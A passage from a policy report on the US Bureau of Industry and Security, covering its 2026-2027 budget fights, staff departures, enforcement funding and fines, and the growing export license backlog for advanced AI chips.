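The dispute was about a budget maneuver that affected many programs, so it is weak evidence that the administration wanted a smaller BIS. About two months later, the administration asked for the largest increase in the bureau's history. It also proposed dropping the emergency designation from the bureau's appropriation, so the whole amount would be ordinary funding.

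### The compromise for 2026

The administration requested $303 million and 830 positions for BIS for 2026, and House appropriators included the full amount in their bill. This was $112 million more than the enacted level for 2025, and $132 million more than BIS had left after the White House withheld $20 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*. The Senate committee voted 19 to 10 for a bill that included $211 million for BIS, according to the same publication's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*. The bill covered several departments, and a dispute over the FBI had delayed it, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators regarded BIS.

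The final amount of $235 million was much closer to the Senate's figure. It raised BIS's budget by $44 million over the enacted level for 2025, about 39 percent of the increase BIS had asked for.

Most of this apparently went to enforcement. The enforcement unit had $86 million and 247 positions in fiscal year 2024, and Kessler put its 2026 level at $122 million and 299 positions. If both figures count the same things, the unit gained $36 million and 52 positions, fewer than the 226 BIS had asked for.

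### What the increases would buy

BIS requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027. Its two most recent requests divide the new money in much the same way, as the following table shows. The 2027 enforcement figure is the difference between the 2026 and 2027 levels that Kessler gave Congress.

| Purpose | Increase requested for 2026 | Increase requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | $106 million, 226 positions | $179 million, 370 positions |
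| Engineers who support enforcement | $6 million, 19 positions | $11.7 million, 38 positions |
| Section 232 tariff investigations | None | About $20 million, 40 positions |
| License review | None | None |
| Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services | None | None |
| Processing compute reports | None | None |

The 2026 enforcement money would have paid for 18 more export control officers abroad and 193 more special agents, at a time when BIS had about 150 criminal investigators. The 2027 request would add 290 agents and increase the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, at a combined cost of $151.9 million, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, an article for exporters. Mollenkamp reports in *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* that the same item also includes 23 support specialists. The request would also add 57 people to generate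 leads and help prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The 290, 23 and 57 positions add up to the 370 in the table.

The engineers would work in Export Administration, but BIS wants them mainly to support enforcement cases, including as technical witnesses. BIS asked for 19 engineers in 2026 to keep roughly one technical specialist for every five investigators. An engineer who can judge what a shipment of chips can do could also estimate how large a training run a cluster allows, but most of these engineers' time would already be committed to the new agents' cases.

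Neither request includes an increase for the officers who review license applications. For 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security planned a "leaner organization" in Export Administration and intended to save effort by removing unnecessary license requirements. But it also expected the unit's workload to grow considerably, partly because a new program would require American investors to notify the government of certain investments in China and other countries of concern. Officials would have to analyze those notices with no additional money for the work.

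The office that would probably receive reports on cloud customers belongs to the bureau's management unit. The 2026 request kept that unit at $30.9 million and 120 positions, the same as in 2024. Kessler asked for no increase for the office in 2027 either.

Neither request has a line item for reading compute reports. This is partly because BIS sent Congress its 2027 request in April 2026, seven months before the remote access rule. The analysts who generate enforcement leads do the most similar work. They could, for example, compare the monthly chip reports with customs and ownership records, but they would have to do this on top of their existing work on suspicious buyers.

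BIS can assign people to the reports even though its budget has no line for them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would give BIS a single sum of $414,189,000 for export administration and national security activities, without reserving any of it for agents or tariff investigations. BIS could keep $94 million of that sum past the end of the year, until it is spent. If Congress passed that text, the bureau would have some freedom to build a small team for compute reports, though Congress usually expects an agency to explain large departures from its plans.

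### Two figures for the enforcement budget

Kessler told Congress that $301 million of the 2027 request is for enforcement, but Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, puts the figure at about $255 million.

The smaller figure cannot cover the whole enforcement unit, which had $122 million in 2026. The new agents and overseas officers would cost another $151.9 million, for a total of about $274 million, not counting the 57 additional people who would work on leads and cases.

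The $255 million may be only the part of the enforcement budget that the government classifies as defense-related. In BIS's 2026 request, $158 million of the enforcement unit's $192 million, or 82 percent, was defense-related. That is close to the 85 percent that $255 million would make up of $301 million. The match is rough because the defense categories do not follow the bureau's internal divisions exactly. The same request lists $39.7 million in defense-related money for management, although the management unit's whole budget is $30.9 million.

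Alternatively, $255 million might be the budget for agents and overseas officers without the analysts. The gap between that figure and $301 million is $46 million. About $27 million of the requested increase is left after the cost of the agents and officers, and presumably pays for the 57 additional positions. The other $19 million of the gap could then be the cost of the analysts BIS already employs. It is unclear from the available budget figures which explanation is right, but $301 million is the better number for the unit as a whole.

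### The case for a larger budget

Kessler bases his argument mainly on the workload. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". His request would slightly more than double its size, so even full funding would leave it far smaller than he says it should be.

Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to the appropriations committees that AI had greatly expanded the bureau's duties. He pointed to Justice Department cases in which smugglers had sent billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to China, often through shell companies in places with little enforcement. He argued that BIS needed more officers on the ground and a long-overdue modernization of its technical systems. The House select committee on China had also called for more money for the bureau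 in April 2025.

Carson's point about technical systems matters a good deal for compute reports. With a searchable database, an official could find every filing that names a particular parent company in seconds, but they might never connect those filings if they were separate documents in a folder. Nearly all the new money would pay for people, though, and such systems are not among the two increases in the 2026 request or the main items in the 2027 request.

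### Whether enforcement pays for itself

Howard Lutnick, who succeeded Raimondo as commerce secretary, told House appropriators in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Mondaq quotes him as saying that agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually".

The bureau's own figures support this range. BIS reported that each special agent had generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. The enforcement positions in the 2026 request would have cost about $470,000 each ($106 million divided by 226), so an average agent would bring in about seven times the cost of the position.

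Penalties vary enormously from year to year, though. In the last fiscal year before the 2026 request, BIS imposed just over $6.5 million in civil penalties and obtained nearly $5 million in criminal fines. That is roughly $77,000 for each of its approximately 150 agents, well below what an agent costs, and about 13 percent of the $86 million that Congress provided for the enforcement unit in fiscal year 2024. Kessler reported a total of $324 million for 2025, which would easily cover the unit's budget. Whether enforcement makes or loses money in a given year therefore depends heavily on whether BIS closes a very large case, such as the $1.19 billion settlement with the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2017.

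It is also unclear what the average includes. If 150 agents each brought in $3.3 million a year, the total would be about $500 million, far more than the 2025 total, which Kessler presented as a dramatic improvement. BIS may have had fewer agents for much of the period. It may also credit its agents with penalties that other agencies collected in joint cases. Congress cannot easily check the claim without the underlying figures.

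Even with a sound average, Congress would not know how much the next 290 agents would bring in. Only a limited number of large companies have committed serious violations and can afford a nine-figure settlement, and BIS presumably pursues the most promising cases already. But BIS says its agents are so busy that many potential violations go unaddressed. If so, new agents would have plenty of cases to pursue. They could therefore increase total penalties while bringing in less per agent than current agents do.

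The argument from fines is even weaker for work on compute reports. A report might lead BIS to deny a license, put a cloud company on the Entity List or ask a foreign government to inspect a data center, none of which produces a fine. A shell company that smuggled chips may have no money left to pay one by the time an agent finds it. If Congress judged the bureau by its fines, BIS would have a reason to prefer cases against large, solvent companies over cases that might do more to keep computing power away from restricted users.

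Fines go to the Treasury, so collecting more of them does not by itself give BIS more to spend. The bureau still needs an appropriation, which the committees have to fit into a limited total. Fees paid by companies would work differently, but BIS's budget request does not rely on them.

### Objections from appropriators and exporters

Few appropriators have argued openly that BIS should stay small. They have resisted mostly by proposing less money. The Senate committee proposed $92 million less than the House for 2026 and $36 million less for 2027. Its 2027 figure is still $179 million above the 2026 level, about equal to the whole increase Kessler wants for enforcement. Senators could therefore fund all the new enforcement positions, but only by leaving out the engineers and tariff analysts or finding savings elsewhere.

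The increase in BIS's budget also depends on cuts to other agencies. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would raise the bureau's budget by 91.5 percent while cutting the Commerce Department as a whole by 8.8 percent. It would cut the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does much of the government's technical work on measurement and standards, by almost 30 percent. The International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, would receive $420 million, compared with $590 million in the Senate draft. The two committees are closer on BIS than on the rest of the department, so disputes unrelated to export controls could still delay a deal on the bureau's budget.

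Exporters object to how BIS would use the money. According to Mondaq, nothing in the 2027 request would reduce the license backlog or improve BIS's guidance to companies. An exporter could therefore face more investigators without getting a faster answer on whether a sale is legal.

This objection has become more serious since the remote access rule. BIS now receives new license applications under the rule, some from foreign data centers that have never dealt with the bureau. These data centers will need advice on questions such as how to count computing power across several customers. If BIS answers slowly or not at all, more of them may break the rule by mistake, and the new agents would spend time on violations that a clear answer could have prevented.

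### The 2027 appropriation in December 2026

BIS does not yet have a budget for 2027. President Trump signed a continuing resolution on 2 September 2026 that funds the government through 11 December. By 30 November, none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The House had passed three and the Senate none. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had released its draft Commerce bill only on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, and had not yet debated or amended it.

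Another stopgap is the most likely outcome. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate committee, expected one to last until February or March. The administration has suggested 31 March. Disagreement over money for the war with Iran could still prevent a deal and cause the third lapse in government funding in 2026.

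The White House can ask for exceptions, known as anomalies, to a stopgap when an agency urgently needs more than last year's amount. Rosenberg's summary of the administration's 12-page list includes missile defense, submarines, the Artemis moon program and wildfire suppression, but not BIS.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, so a new majority may write the final bill. This might not hurt BIS, since senior Democrats were among those who objected most strongly when the White House withheld the bureau's money in 2025. But they could divide the money differently within the bureau, for example by giving less to tariff investigations.

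The delay is awkward for compute reports because the monthly chip reports have just begun and data centers that already serve Chinese companies need licenses by mid-February. Unless Congress makes an exception, BIS will have to handle both the reports and the license applications at roughly its 2026 funding level. If the next stopgap runs to 31 March, half the fiscal year will be over before BIS can start spending a larger budget, and it will then have to recruit and train new staff.

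## The bureau's staff

BIS has fewer employees than its budget pays for. GAO's count of 52 vacancies among 585 funded positions implies that about 533 people worked at the bureau at the end of fiscal year 2024. The gap has probably grown since then, because the bureau appears to have gained funded positions and lost employees.

### Growth between 2013 and 2024

BIS had 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013, so the total rose by 182 in 11 years. More than half of the increase, 104 positions, went to the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which does not administer export controls. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, and Export Administration from 217 to 218.

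Export Administration's work grew much faster than that. The table shows workload figures that BIS gave to GAO. The last two rows cover Export Enforcement's work, and the others cover Export Administration's.

| Activity | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Decisions on whether a transaction needs a license | 2,222 | 3,411 | +54% |
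| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
| Requests to classify an item | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |
| Reviews of which agency controls an item | 1,203 | 191 | −84% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Preventive enforcement actions, and cases that led to charges | 1,403 | 1,846 | +32% |

For every funded position in Export Administration, BIS processed about 114 license applications in 2013 and about 174 a decade later. Export Enforcement carried out about six end-use checks per position at both dates, so its staffing roughly kept up with those checks. These ratios are rough because they divide the work of 2023 by the positions of 2024, and many people in both units do other work. License applications rose by about 13,200, while two other kinds of request fell by only about 2,900 in total.

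Advanced chips account for only part of the growth. BIS took over the licensing of certain firearms from the State Department in March 2020, and it attributes much of its recent workload to the controls imposed on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The table also counts all applications equally, whether they concern a shipment of optical sights or 5,000 chips for a data center in Malaysia. GAO pointed out that these measures don't account for the time or staff each task requires.

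Some of BIS's apparent growth only filled existing vacancies. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Congress gave the bureau $22 million in emergency money, and BIS used some of it to create 57 temporary positions. In 2023 and 2024 it converted 56 of them to fill vacant permanent jobs, 30 in Export Administration and 26 in Export Enforcement. Without those temporary hires, BIS might have ended 2024 with about twice as many vacancies.

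### No long-term workforce plan

Each year, BIS decides how many people it needs when it prepares its budget request. GAO found that BIS has no bureau-wide workforce plan. Such a plan would estimate how much work is coming, how long each task takes and which skills the bureau will lack. The federal personnel office recommends that agencies plan two or three years ahead.

In 2016 BIS published an assessment of how often its staff performed each task and how long the task took. It planned to base its budgets for 2018 to 2022 on the results, but the auditors found no mention of the plan in its budget requests after fiscal year 2017. BIS could not tell them whether anyone had used it later, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

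More recent efforts to estimate staffing needs were narrower. A contractor estimated the workload and staffing of the communications technology office, but not of the two units that handle export controls. In March 2024 BIS wrote an assessment that called for more enforcement staff and technical experts. BIS told GAO that the numbers came from a staffing model, but the material it gave GAO did not include the model.

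BIS officials cited "volatility in the fiscal environment" as a reason for not forecasting beyond the next budget request. This explanation has some merit, since the bureau had three flat budgets in a row and lost $20 million from one of them halfway through the year. But a longer-term plan is also useful when money is short. BIS would need one to judge whether moving five licensing officers to compute reports would do more good than leaving them where they are, and Congress would need one to understand why the bureau asked for 290 new agents and no new licensing officers.

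Commerce agreed that BIS should write such a plan, but it later declined to respond further to the audit. In May 2026 it confirmed that it had no update. GAO still lists the recommendation as open and as a priority.

### Departures in 2025 and 2026

BIS lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, between 2024 and April 2026, according to a Bloomberg analysis described in Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*. Bloomberg used federal personnel data, agency records and changes in LinkedIn profiles.

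The 19 percent refers to all staff. Bloomberg gave a separate figure of nearly 20 percent for turnover among the people who write rules and review licenses. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because turnover normally includes people whom the employer replaces. Tom's Hardware says that BIS has lost a fifth of its licensing staff, which would follow from Bloomberg's figure only if BIS had replaced nobody who left.

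If 101 people were 19 percent of the staff, BIS started with about 532 employees, which closely matches the official record of 533 filled positions at the end of fiscal year 2024. After losing them, it would have had around 430 employees in April 2026.

Meanwhile the number of funded positions rose. BIS requested 1,077 positions for 2027, about 450 of them new, so its 2026 budget paid for roughly 630. With 430 employees, it would have about 200 vacancies, or nearly a third of all positions, compared with 9 percent in 2024. This estimate combines figures from two sources that may use different counting methods, and BIS has presumably hired some people since April. Even half as many vacancies would be a serious shortage, which a larger appropriation alone would not fix.

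BIS may not have lost a larger share of its staff than the rest of the Commerce Department. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited a GAO finding that the department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. That suggests the administration's government-wide staff cuts explain much of BIS's losses. But former officials also blame the way Lutnick and Kessler ran the bureau, and staff who were already unhappy would have been more likely to accept an offer to leave.

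Former officials who spoke to CBS News estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left BIS in 18 months, including experts in semiconductor technology and export enforcement, according to the conservative news site RedState. The estimate is compatible with Bloomberg's count because it covers only skilled staff. However, the former officials cannot see current personnel files, and "up to 50" could mean considerably fewer. BIS has only 33 technical staff to support its investigators, so losing even five chip specialists would be noticeable.

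In a letter of 29 July to Lutnick and Kessler, Warren asked how many employees had left BIS since 20 January 2025, how many of their jobs BIS had eliminated and how many it had refilled, and whether the loss of staff explained the slower licensing (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She asked for a reply by 12 August. A full answer would settle most of the uncertainty about Bloomberg's figures, because it would separate departures from net losses. Warren's party was in the minority when she wrote, but it will control the Senate from January and could then press harder for the information.

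Some posts abroad may also be unfilled. Kessler gave Congress a figure of 25 enforcement officials overseas in fiscal year 2026, while RedState puts the number of special agents abroad at about a dozen. The figures probably differ because some of the 25 are not special agents, or are new posts that BIS has yet to fill. Sending an agent overseas takes longer than hiring one at home because the State Department and the host government usually have to agree. The overseas posts matter because staff in Washington cannot replace an official who visits a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, to check whether the chips are there.

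### The bureau's account of its hiring

A Commerce Department official told The Atlantic in November 2026 that BIS staffing had increased, but gave no numbers, according to Raw Story's *Lutnick's 'completely inappropriate' move put chip-smuggling cops on security duty* (2026). RedState describes the statement as being about the number of BIS agents.

The claim is plausible if the official meant agents. BIS reported about 150 criminal investigators in its request for fiscal year 2026. The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon’s Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed* says The Atlantic's sources put the number at about 200. Congress had funded about 50 more enforcement positions in the meantime. The number of agents could have risen while the number of engineers and licensing officers fell.

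If the official meant the whole bureau, the claim is much harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's figures. To exceed its 2024 staff, BIS would have had to hire more than 100 people in the seven months after April, in addition to replacing anyone else who left. The claim could also be true in a weaker sense, if the official was comparing staffing in November with its lowest point earlier in the year.

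Federal hiring policy has probably pushed in the same direction. President Trump froze civilian hiring on 20 January 2025 and extended the freeze until October. The order exempted jobs in national security and public safety, and a criminal investigator fits that description more obviously than a data specialist, though BIS could have argued that nearly all its work concerns national security.

### The skills that compute reports require

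To make full use of compute reports, BIS needs expertise in at least chip engineering, machine learning, corporate ownership research, and data engineering. GAO counted positions by unit rather than by skill, so its totals do not show how many people BIS has in each field.

Chip engineering is the field where BIS has the most experience. An engineer can check whether a product's stated performance is right, whether a seller has classified it correctly, and whether a supposedly ordinary processor could serve as an AI chip. BIS already makes such judgments for licenses and criminal cases. But its technical staff have to cover all controlled goods, including sensors, aircraft parts and machine tools, so not all of the 33 who support investigators are chip specialists.

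Understanding machine learning is a different skill from chip engineering. A chip engineer can calculate a cluster's speed from its parts, but to judge what the customer is doing with it, an official has to know how developers divide a training run among chips, how much of the theoretical speed they usually achieve, and how the records of a training run differ from those of a service that answers users' questions. This knowledge would help BIS check whether a data center that claims the exemption for recommender systems is running one. It goes out of date quickly because developers keep changing how they train models.

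BIS could borrow some of this expertise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, also part of the Commerce Department, has employed specialists to test AI models. The Energy Department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers at its national laboratories. A few days of advice a month might be enough while there are few reports. A borrowed expert would have a main job elsewhere, and BIS would need someone on its own staff who knew which questions to ask.

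Research into corporate ownership is closer to the work BIS's analysts already do when they vet foreign buyers. A cloud customer's parent may own it through a holding company in a place that keeps owners' names secret, and much of the evidence is in Chinese. Demand for these analysts will rise sharply if the 50 percent ownership rule takes effect in January, because the same people would probably have to answer questions about both the rule and cloud customers.

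A data engineer builds and maintains the systems that let others search and combine records. For the monthly chip reports, an engineer could write software to match different spellings of a company's name, find most of the chips that appear twice, and flag the rest for a person to check. BIS told GAO that it needed modern data analysis and an updated system for managing cases. It had made small improvements to its licensing database as money allowed, and its 2025 budget request included $3.5 million to begin a broader modernization.

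One or two good data engineers might be enough to handle the reports now required, and they would save analysts a lot of time. BIS has requested hundreds of agents, but this would do little to supply those engineers. Agents could obtain a provider's records, but someone else would first have to notice that the provider's filings were inconsistent.

### Pay and eligibility

The government can rarely match what chip companies pay. Most federal office workers are on a pay scale called the General Schedule, which tops out at a little under $200,000 a year. Nvidia or a leading AI developer can offer an experienced engineer several times as much once company shares are included. Special agents can earn a 25 percent supplement for long and irregular hours, but it is for criminal investigators and would not help BIS recruit an engineer.

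Other rules further reduce the number of people the bureau can recruit. Federal agencies can generally hire only US citizens, and many machine learning researchers and chip engineers in the United States are foreign nationals. New employees who need access to classified records must get a security clearance, which can take months. Ethics law would normally require an engineer hired from Nvidia to sell any substantial holding of its shares before working on decisions that affect the company.

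BIS can fill some AI jobs through direct hire, a faster process than the standard one, which federal agencies can use for jobs that are unusually hard to fill. The federal personnel office approved it for several kinds of AI specialist in 2023. Direct hire does not raise the salary, so BIS's best candidates are probably people who want the experience or care about the mission, including recent graduates and engineers late in their careers. They can do the job well, but many will not stay long, which is another reason for BIS to write down how it analyzes reports.

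### Tariffs, cars and the war with Iran

The remaining employees have several other jobs that their superiors are likely to put ahead of compute reports. The clearest example is the Section 232 tariff investigations. Commerce must by law report its findings to the president within 270 days of starting each investigation, while there is no similar deadline for reading monthly chip reports.

For 2027, BIS requested 40 people for this work, equal to 18 percent of Export Administration's positions in 2024. Until Congress provides those positions, existing staff have to do the work. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg's sources said that BIS was struggling to handle the added work of tariff investigations and reviews of AI chip exports. They also said that the bureau's top officials had been occupied with the war with Iran since late February 2026.

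The communications technology office is still busy with its rule on connected vehicles. According to GAO, the concern behind the rule is that a connected car can collect information about an area or critical infrastructure. The office's staff know how to study foreign suppliers, and some of that skill would apply to reports on cloud customers, but they could not take on many such reports without slowing the work on vehicles.

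### Agents assigned to guard the commerce secretary

The Atlantic reported on 24 November 2026 that the Commerce Department had moved BIS agents to Lutnick's personal security detail after some of his regular guards quit. Five people with knowledge of the matter told the magazine that the agents traveled on his private jet and guarded his homes. Two former officials said that three or four agents guarded him at a time, according to Raw Story.

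The department confirmed that it had made temporary assignments, as International Business Times' *Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security* (2026) also reports. It said that Lutnick faced the most serious credible threats in the department's history and that some agents were "temporarily detailed to augment executive protection". Former officials said that he wanted protection like that of other Cabinet members. Both explanations could be true. One current official objected that the agents were professional investigators with no training in protection, and The Daily Beast notes that the department has its own Office of Security.

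Three or four agents are about 2 percent of the bureau's agents, a small loss compared with the departures. But each field agent has 23 to 26 cases by BIS's count, so four typical agents would leave roughly 100 cases for colleagues to take on or postpone. If different agents took turns, the assignments would have interrupted more investigations, each for a shorter time. It is unclear how long the arrangement lasted, and RedState says it is not known whether it harmed any chip smuggling case.

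The timing was also awkward for the department's budget request, which would pay for another 290 agents. Members of Congress can reasonably ask how Lutnick used the agents he had before they approve the money. Commerce's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, may answer part of that question. The office opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced computing chips on 20 November, four days before The Atlantic published its article.

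## The license queue

BIS has more practice with license applications than with any other kind of compute report, so its record with them is the best available guide to how it would handle the newer kinds. It took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in fiscal year 2023, and some exporters say they have waited more than a year.

### From filing to decision

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 2,000 advanced chips to a Malaysian cloud company. The server maker applies for a license through BIS's online portal. BIS estimates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that the form takes about half an hour to fill in. Collecting the facts about the buyer can take much longer. Applying is free because Title 50 of the *United States Code* bars fees for license applications.

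BIS then has nine calendar days for an initial review, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If the application lacks information or contains errors, BIS can return it. Otherwise BIS usually refers it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that misses this deadline counts as having no objection.

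If the departments disagree, the case can pass through four more stages. Executive Order 12981, issued in 1995, sets a time limit for each stage, and the limits add up to 90 days.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial review | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Referral | Defense, Energy and State make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints | 14 | 53 |
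| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Senior officials, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | The secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | The president | 5 to appeal | 90 |

The chair of the Operating Committee decides alone after hearing the other departments, so Commerce's view can prevail unless another department appeals. Few disputes are important enough to need a cabinet secretary's time, so most presumably end in one of the two lower committees.

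BIS must decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. This limit excludes some periods, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question, so an application can lawfully remain open for longer. Congress has also stated a nonbinding opinion that licensing should generally take 30 days.

Even the 90-day limit is hard for an applicant to enforce. An applicant does not automatically receive a license when BIS misses the deadline, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau's licensing decisions from most ordinary court review. In practice, an applicant still waiting after 90 days can call the bureau, complain to Congress or give up the sale.

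### What the reviewing departments can see

GAO found that BIS processes license applications in an unclassified system, while the other departments review them in a classified one that the Defense Department runs. BIS keeps its reports on foreign buyers outside that classified system, on a website that few reviewers can open.

Some reviewers told GAO that they had at times recommended denying an application to start a dispute, because BIS then shares more information with everyone involved. An Energy Department official who only wanted to read a file on the Malaysian buyer could therefore extend a 39-day case to 53 days or more.

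BIS told GAO that it could change its own system to send documents to the classified one, but the Defense Department would have to add any new functions to the classified system. More money for BIS would therefore pay for only part of the work.

### License conditions that BIS removed

Defense Department officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from licenses without consulting them, and they gave seven examples. The Operating Committee had already agreed on those conditions. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore and Ukraine, among other places. Defense officials discovered the changes only when they looked up the old licenses as precedents for new applications.

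BIS said it had removed conditions from five of the seven licenses. It said the conditions in three cases repeated promises the exporter had already made, and those in the other two concerned items or uses that were not part of the sale. BIS relied on a memorandum it had sent the other departments in 2014 about standard license wording. Defense officials replied that both departments' leaders agreed the memorandum did not let BIS remove conditions on its own.

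If BIS described the five cases accurately, the removals probably made little practical difference. Seven examples chosen by one department can't show how often such removals happen. The removals do more harm to bargaining between departments. Defense might accept a sale of chips only because the license limits who can use them remotely. If BIS can delete that limit afterward, Defense has a reason to recommend denial instead.

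BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing such conditions and to send disagreements through the dispute procedure. GAO was not convinced that this would solve the problem, because in all seven cases BIS had made the changes after the dispute procedure ended. More disputes would also lengthen the queue. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before changing their conditions and agree with them on new written guidance. Commerce accepted both recommendations.

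### Official processing times

The latest official figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. The report does not include the number of applications for 2024.

| Period | Applications processed | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| Calendar year 2024 | Not given | 60 days |
| Calendar year 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days |

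The count for 2025 was 20 percent below the average for 2019 to 2023, according to a July 2026 letter from Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee. That implies an earlier average of about 38,000 a year.

Almost all of the increase in processing time had happened by the end of 2024, before the current administration took office. Warren's letter compares 2025 with 2023 and omits 2024, which makes the current leadership look responsible for the whole slowdown. Zheng (2026) makes the same comparison in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, a survey report for the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China.

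Some caution about the 60-day figure is warranted because it comes from the current leadership, which benefits from the comparison, and because Warren was still asking BIS for a separate 2024 annual report in July 2026.

### The pause of February 2025

BIS began to hold many applications around 5 February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review*. The Semiconductor Industry Association told its members there was no formal hold. It said the acting under secretary, James Rockas, had asked to review licenses to check that they matched the new administration's policy, and that licensing officers had marked some applications "on hold" because of the legal deadlines. But nine lawyers and advisers said BIS employees had told companies and law firms of a pause with no known end date. Some urgent applications could still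 go through.

The pause had run for two weeks when that article appeared, but it lasted much longer. Bloomberg reported in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, carried by Transport Topics, that officials had told licensing officers to suspend all processing and that the instruction was still in effect in March. Bloomberg had seen photographs of a licensing officer's written procedures, so its report is stronger evidence than the lawyers' secondhand accounts.

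On 1 August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of export license applications were stalled, and that one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades (carried by MarineLink as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals*, 2025). The delays affected sensors, radar and sonar for Latin America as well as chipmaking equipment for China. BIS was still approving some licenses, especially for exports to allies.

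### What the 76-day average covers

According to data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members, BIS took an average of 38 days in 2023 and 76 days in the first half of 2025 to process their applications to export chips to allied countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. These figures are widely repeated, and Tom's Hardware, for example, mistakenly presents 76 days as the bureau's general turnaround time.

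These applications are unusual. A person familiar with the bureau's work told Bloomberg that chips bound for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist. Such cases would probably have taken longer than 38 days in 2023 too, so the comparison cannot show that processing times doubled. For the bureau as a whole, 62 days is the better figure.

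Companies in the chip industry describe much longer waits than that. CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March 2026, and 56 percent of those who answered put their average review time above 180 days. Only 22 percent said it was within the 90-day limit. Companies that named China as a main export market reported a median of 210 days, while the others reported 135. In Zheng's July 2026 survey, 66 percent of companies had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years.

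Each survey had only 31 respondents, and trade groups with an interest in faster licensing helped recruit them. CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Zheng's percentages are also shares of companies rather than of applications, so a company with 50 quick approvals and one stuck application is among the 66 percent.

The survey results on chips and China can be accurate without contradicting the official average. If BIS processed 90 percent of applications in 35 days and the other 10 percent in 300 days, the average would be about 62 days. Most exporters would notice little change, but a chip company could wait most of a year for a decision on almost every application.

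### The number of open applications

BIS does not regularly publish how many applications are waiting, but Little's law gives an estimate. This result from queueing theory states that

open cases = arrivals per day × average days in the system.

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, or about 84 a day. If applications arrived at the same rate and took an average of 62 days, about 5,200 were open at any time. An average of 38 days would imply about 3,200 open applications, and 76 days about 6,400. In fiscal year 2023, BIS processed 104 applications a day in an average of 38 days, which implies about 3,950 open applications. The queue therefore appears to have grown by about 30 percent while the number of applications BIS processed fell by 20 percent.

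By this estimate, BIS has several thousand open applications even when it works quickly. Reuters' report that thousands were in limbo was therefore alarming because of how long they had been stuck, since that many open applications would be normal.

The formula assumes that about as many applications arrive as leave, and that the average includes every case. Neither assumption holds well for 2025. BIS's average covers only applications it has finished, so if it set 1,000 aside and never decided them, the queue would grow by 1,000 without changing the average.

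Bloomberg's reporting suggests this problem is large. Two people familiar with the data said BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licenses in 2025, while the person familiar with the bureau's work said applications fell by 15 percent. A 25 percent drop to 30,500 implies that BIS processed about 40,700 in 2024. If it also received 40,700 applications in 2024, it would have received about 34,600 in 2025, some 4,100 more than it processed. This is a rough calculation based on figures from anonymous sources, but the true number of open applications could be well above 5,200.

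How long applications have been waiting matters as well as how many there are. In the example above, the tenth of applications that take 300 days would make up about half of the cases open on a given day, which an average would not show. According to Congress Docket, a House bill, H.R. 8289, would require BIS to report every quarter how many applications were at each stage, including on hold, with average and median times by country and type of item. With those figures, Congress could tell whether BIS was slow in general or had stopped deciding a particular group of cases.

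### Why licensing slowed

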